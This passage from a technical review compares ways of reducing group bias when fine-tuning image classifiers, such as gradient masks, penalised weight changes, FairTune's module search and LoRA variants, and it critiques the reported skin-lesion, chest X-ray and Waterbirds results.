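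Together, the two steps raised AUC by 0.082, more than the sum of their separate gains of 0.019 and 0. This fits the idea that the bias lies partly in the features and partly in how the last layer combines them.

The random mask tests whether it matters which weights the method picks. It multiplies each gradient by a random number between 0 and 1, and still achieved about a third of the full gain in AUC and half of the reduction in the gap. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the two-step procedure, or from smaller updates in general. A two-step run with no mask would help separate these explanations, but Yan and colleagues do not report one.

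Much of the remaining AUC gain depends on the last layer. AUC was 0.619 with the soft mask on the extractor and a full reset of the last layer, about the same as with the random mask. Resetting only some of the last-layer weights raised it to 0.668. This is surprising because the second step trains almost entirely on cross-entropy, which has no poor local minima for a linear layer on fixed features. A long enough run should therefore reach much the same result from any starting point, so the benefit of keeping some old weights may depend on stopping early. The soft- and hard-mask versions all differ in the gap by less than the spread between splits.

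For gender on Atlas, the random mask did even better in relative terms, reducing the gap from 0.031 to 0.017. The soft mask reduced it to 0.010 and the hard mask to 0.023.

The X-ray results raise another doubt about the soft mask. Yan and colleagues trained the skin models with stochastic gradient descent, but the X-ray models with Adam. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so multiplying the gradient by a constant barely changes the weight's update. If they applied the mask to the gradients before Adam used them, as they describe, it would have had little effect on the extractor. Consistent with this, the age gap on CheXpert without resetting the last layer was 0.044, the same as for full fine-tuning with balanced images and a penalty. The partial reset lowered it to 0.025.

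Xue and colleagues also compared their hard mask with a random one. On Atlas, they report an AUC of 0.876 and a gap of 0.0037 for their mask, against 0.629 and 0.0105 for the random one. Their other results suggest that these "AUCs" are averages of two precisions. If so, the model with the chosen mask detected one of the 252 malignant lesions and the model with the random mask detected about 70, which would make the second model the better classifier.

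### Which layers the masks pick out

Yan and colleagues found the highest mask values in the early and middle layers of the ResNet-50 for skin tone, and in the deepest group of layers for age on chest X-rays. They suggest that skin tone is a simple visual property that early layers represent, whereas signs of age are more abstract. They add that the skin classifier started with a low AUC and that its early features had more room to improve.

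The explanation agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that tuning early blocks suits changes in pixels. But Yan and colleagues rescale the importances separately in each layer, so one extreme weight can raise or lower the mask values of its whole layer, which makes comparisons between layers unreliable. Tuning only the early layers for skin tone, and then only the late ones, would be a more direct test.

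Xue and colleagues' mask selected mainly weights in early convolutional layers and in batch normalisation, which rescales features between layers. They then picked the early convolutional layers by hand and updated those. On DDI, this gave a skin-tone gap of 0.095, compared with 0.119 for random weights and 0.075 for their original mask. They expected this order, but DDI has too few malignant images of dark skin for such small differences to mean much. For gender on Atlas, updating the early layers did worse than updating random weights.

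### Penalising change from the original weights

Another approach leaves every weight free to move but charges for the movement. Penzel, Stein and Denzler (2024), in *Reducing Bias in Pre-Trained Models by Tuning While Penalizing Change*, keep the original weights θ fixed and train a set of changes δ, which start at zero:

L(f_θ+δ(x), y) + λ‖δ‖

The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is the average of two norms: the sum of absolute changes, which favours leaving most weights unchanged, and the Euclidean length of δ, which discourages large changes. Training stops as soon as the network classifies all the new images correctly.

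They needed only 1 to 32 images, all of which the biased network had misclassified. For the coloured patches in ISIC, for example, they used melanomas with patches pasted beside them. With one or a few images, the penalty improved balanced accuracy on less biased test data. With more, ordinary full fine-tuning did as well or slightly better if it also stopped early. After another 50 steps, full fine-tuning left the melanoma classifier worse than before. One likely reason is that all the new images had the same label, so the network could fit them by predicting melanoma more often.

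The penalty helped most on Camelyon17, the tissue images from different hospitals. With the penalty, training on a single image from the new hospital raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points, while full fine-tuning on one image lowered it. On Waterbirds, full fine-tuning raised ordinary accuracy but cut balanced accuracy by up to 10 points, a drop the penalty prevented. Penzel and colleagues did not test last-layer retraining or report accuracy for each group.

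Lee and colleagues found that penalizing absolute changes to the weights made little difference with 400 group-balanced images. Full fine-tuning got 87.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA with the penalty, compared with 88.0% and 82.2% without it.

### Searching for the parts to update

*FairTune* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) searches for the best parts to update instead of calculating them from gradients. It starts from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with 12 layers of three modules each. Each module can be frozen or trainable, which gives 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations. A search program proposes a combination and a learning rate, fine-tunes the model with an ordinary loss, and measures the AUC on validation images for the group where it is lowest. It uses the results to decide what to try next.

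They tested this on seven medical image collections, with 14 pairs of collection and sensitive attribute. The table shows averages. The gap is the difference in AUC between the best- and worst-served groups.

| What they trained | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.781 | 0.734 | 0.071 |
| All layers | 0.799 | 0.767 | 0.046 |
| Attention modules | 0.815 | 0.779 | 0.057 |
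| Normalisation modules | 0.812 | 0.766 | 0.064 |
| Modules found by the search | 0.857 | 0.831 | 0.036 |

Full fine-tuning had a higher worst-group AUC than last-layer retraining in 11 of the 14 pairs. The three exceptions all came from Harvard-GF3300, a collection of eye images. Full fine-tuning's advantage is not surprising, because the frozen extractor had been trained on ordinary photographs, not medical images. The result is weaker evidence about a classifier that has already been trained on the medical task and only needs debiasing. Training and test images also came from the same collections, so the search was not tested on images from a new hospital or camera.

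Most of the gain in worst-group AUC came from finding a better set of modules, whichever goal guided the search. On five of the collections, the average worst-group AUC was 0.751 with full fine-tuning, 0.804 when the search maximized overall AUC, and 0.822 when it maximized worst-group AUC. The goal mattered more for the gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served groups, which was 0.037 with full fine-tuning, 0.050 with the first goal, and 0.034 with the second. Searching for the best overall AUC therefore helped the worst-served group but helped the best-served group more.

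The best layers to update varied with the dataset and attribute, and no simple rule about early or late layers emerged. However, searches for worst-group AUC consistently froze the first normalisation module and the last four multilayer perceptron modules. On Fitzpatrick-17k, the search took 48 GPU hours, compared with 14 for full fine-tuning with well-chosen settings and about one for a single run.

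### Low-rank updates

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes weights throughout the network but restricts the form of the change. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W + BA

If W is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so LoRA trains only 12,288 numbers for that matrix. Unlike last-layer retraining, LoRA can change the features, but it has less capacity than full fine-tuning to memorise the new images.

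LoRA's smaller capacity might also make rare groups harder to fit. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* by training two vision transformers on UTKFace to recognise gender and age, then comparing the results by race. With the smaller transformer, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning for some groups. For example, it was less accurate at predicting the ages of Black people, the group with the worst results. The difference disappeared with the larger, better pretrained transformer. Varying the rank up to 768, where it no longer restricts the update to a matrix of this size, had no clear effect on accuracy or the equalised-odds gap.

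These experiments looked for side effects of LoRA and did not try to remove an existing bias. The earlier pneumonia tests with MedImageInsight are more relevant to debiasing, and in them LoRA left less bias than training only a last layer. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) applies a similar restriction to the last layer itself. Its method, MARLA, confines the update to a low-rank subspace. It selects the subspace using the probabilities that the original model gives to the correct labels, and it needs no group labels.

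*FairLoRA* (Sukumaran, Feizi and colleagues, 2024) combines LoRA with a fairness penalty and tests it on several vision transformers, including DINO and CLIP. The penalty is the variance of the loss across classes, so it doesn't need group labels. But it can miss a spurious correlation. On Waterbirds, the penalty would be zero if a model had the same average loss for waterbirds and landbirds, even if it misclassified most waterbirds on land and most landbirds on water.
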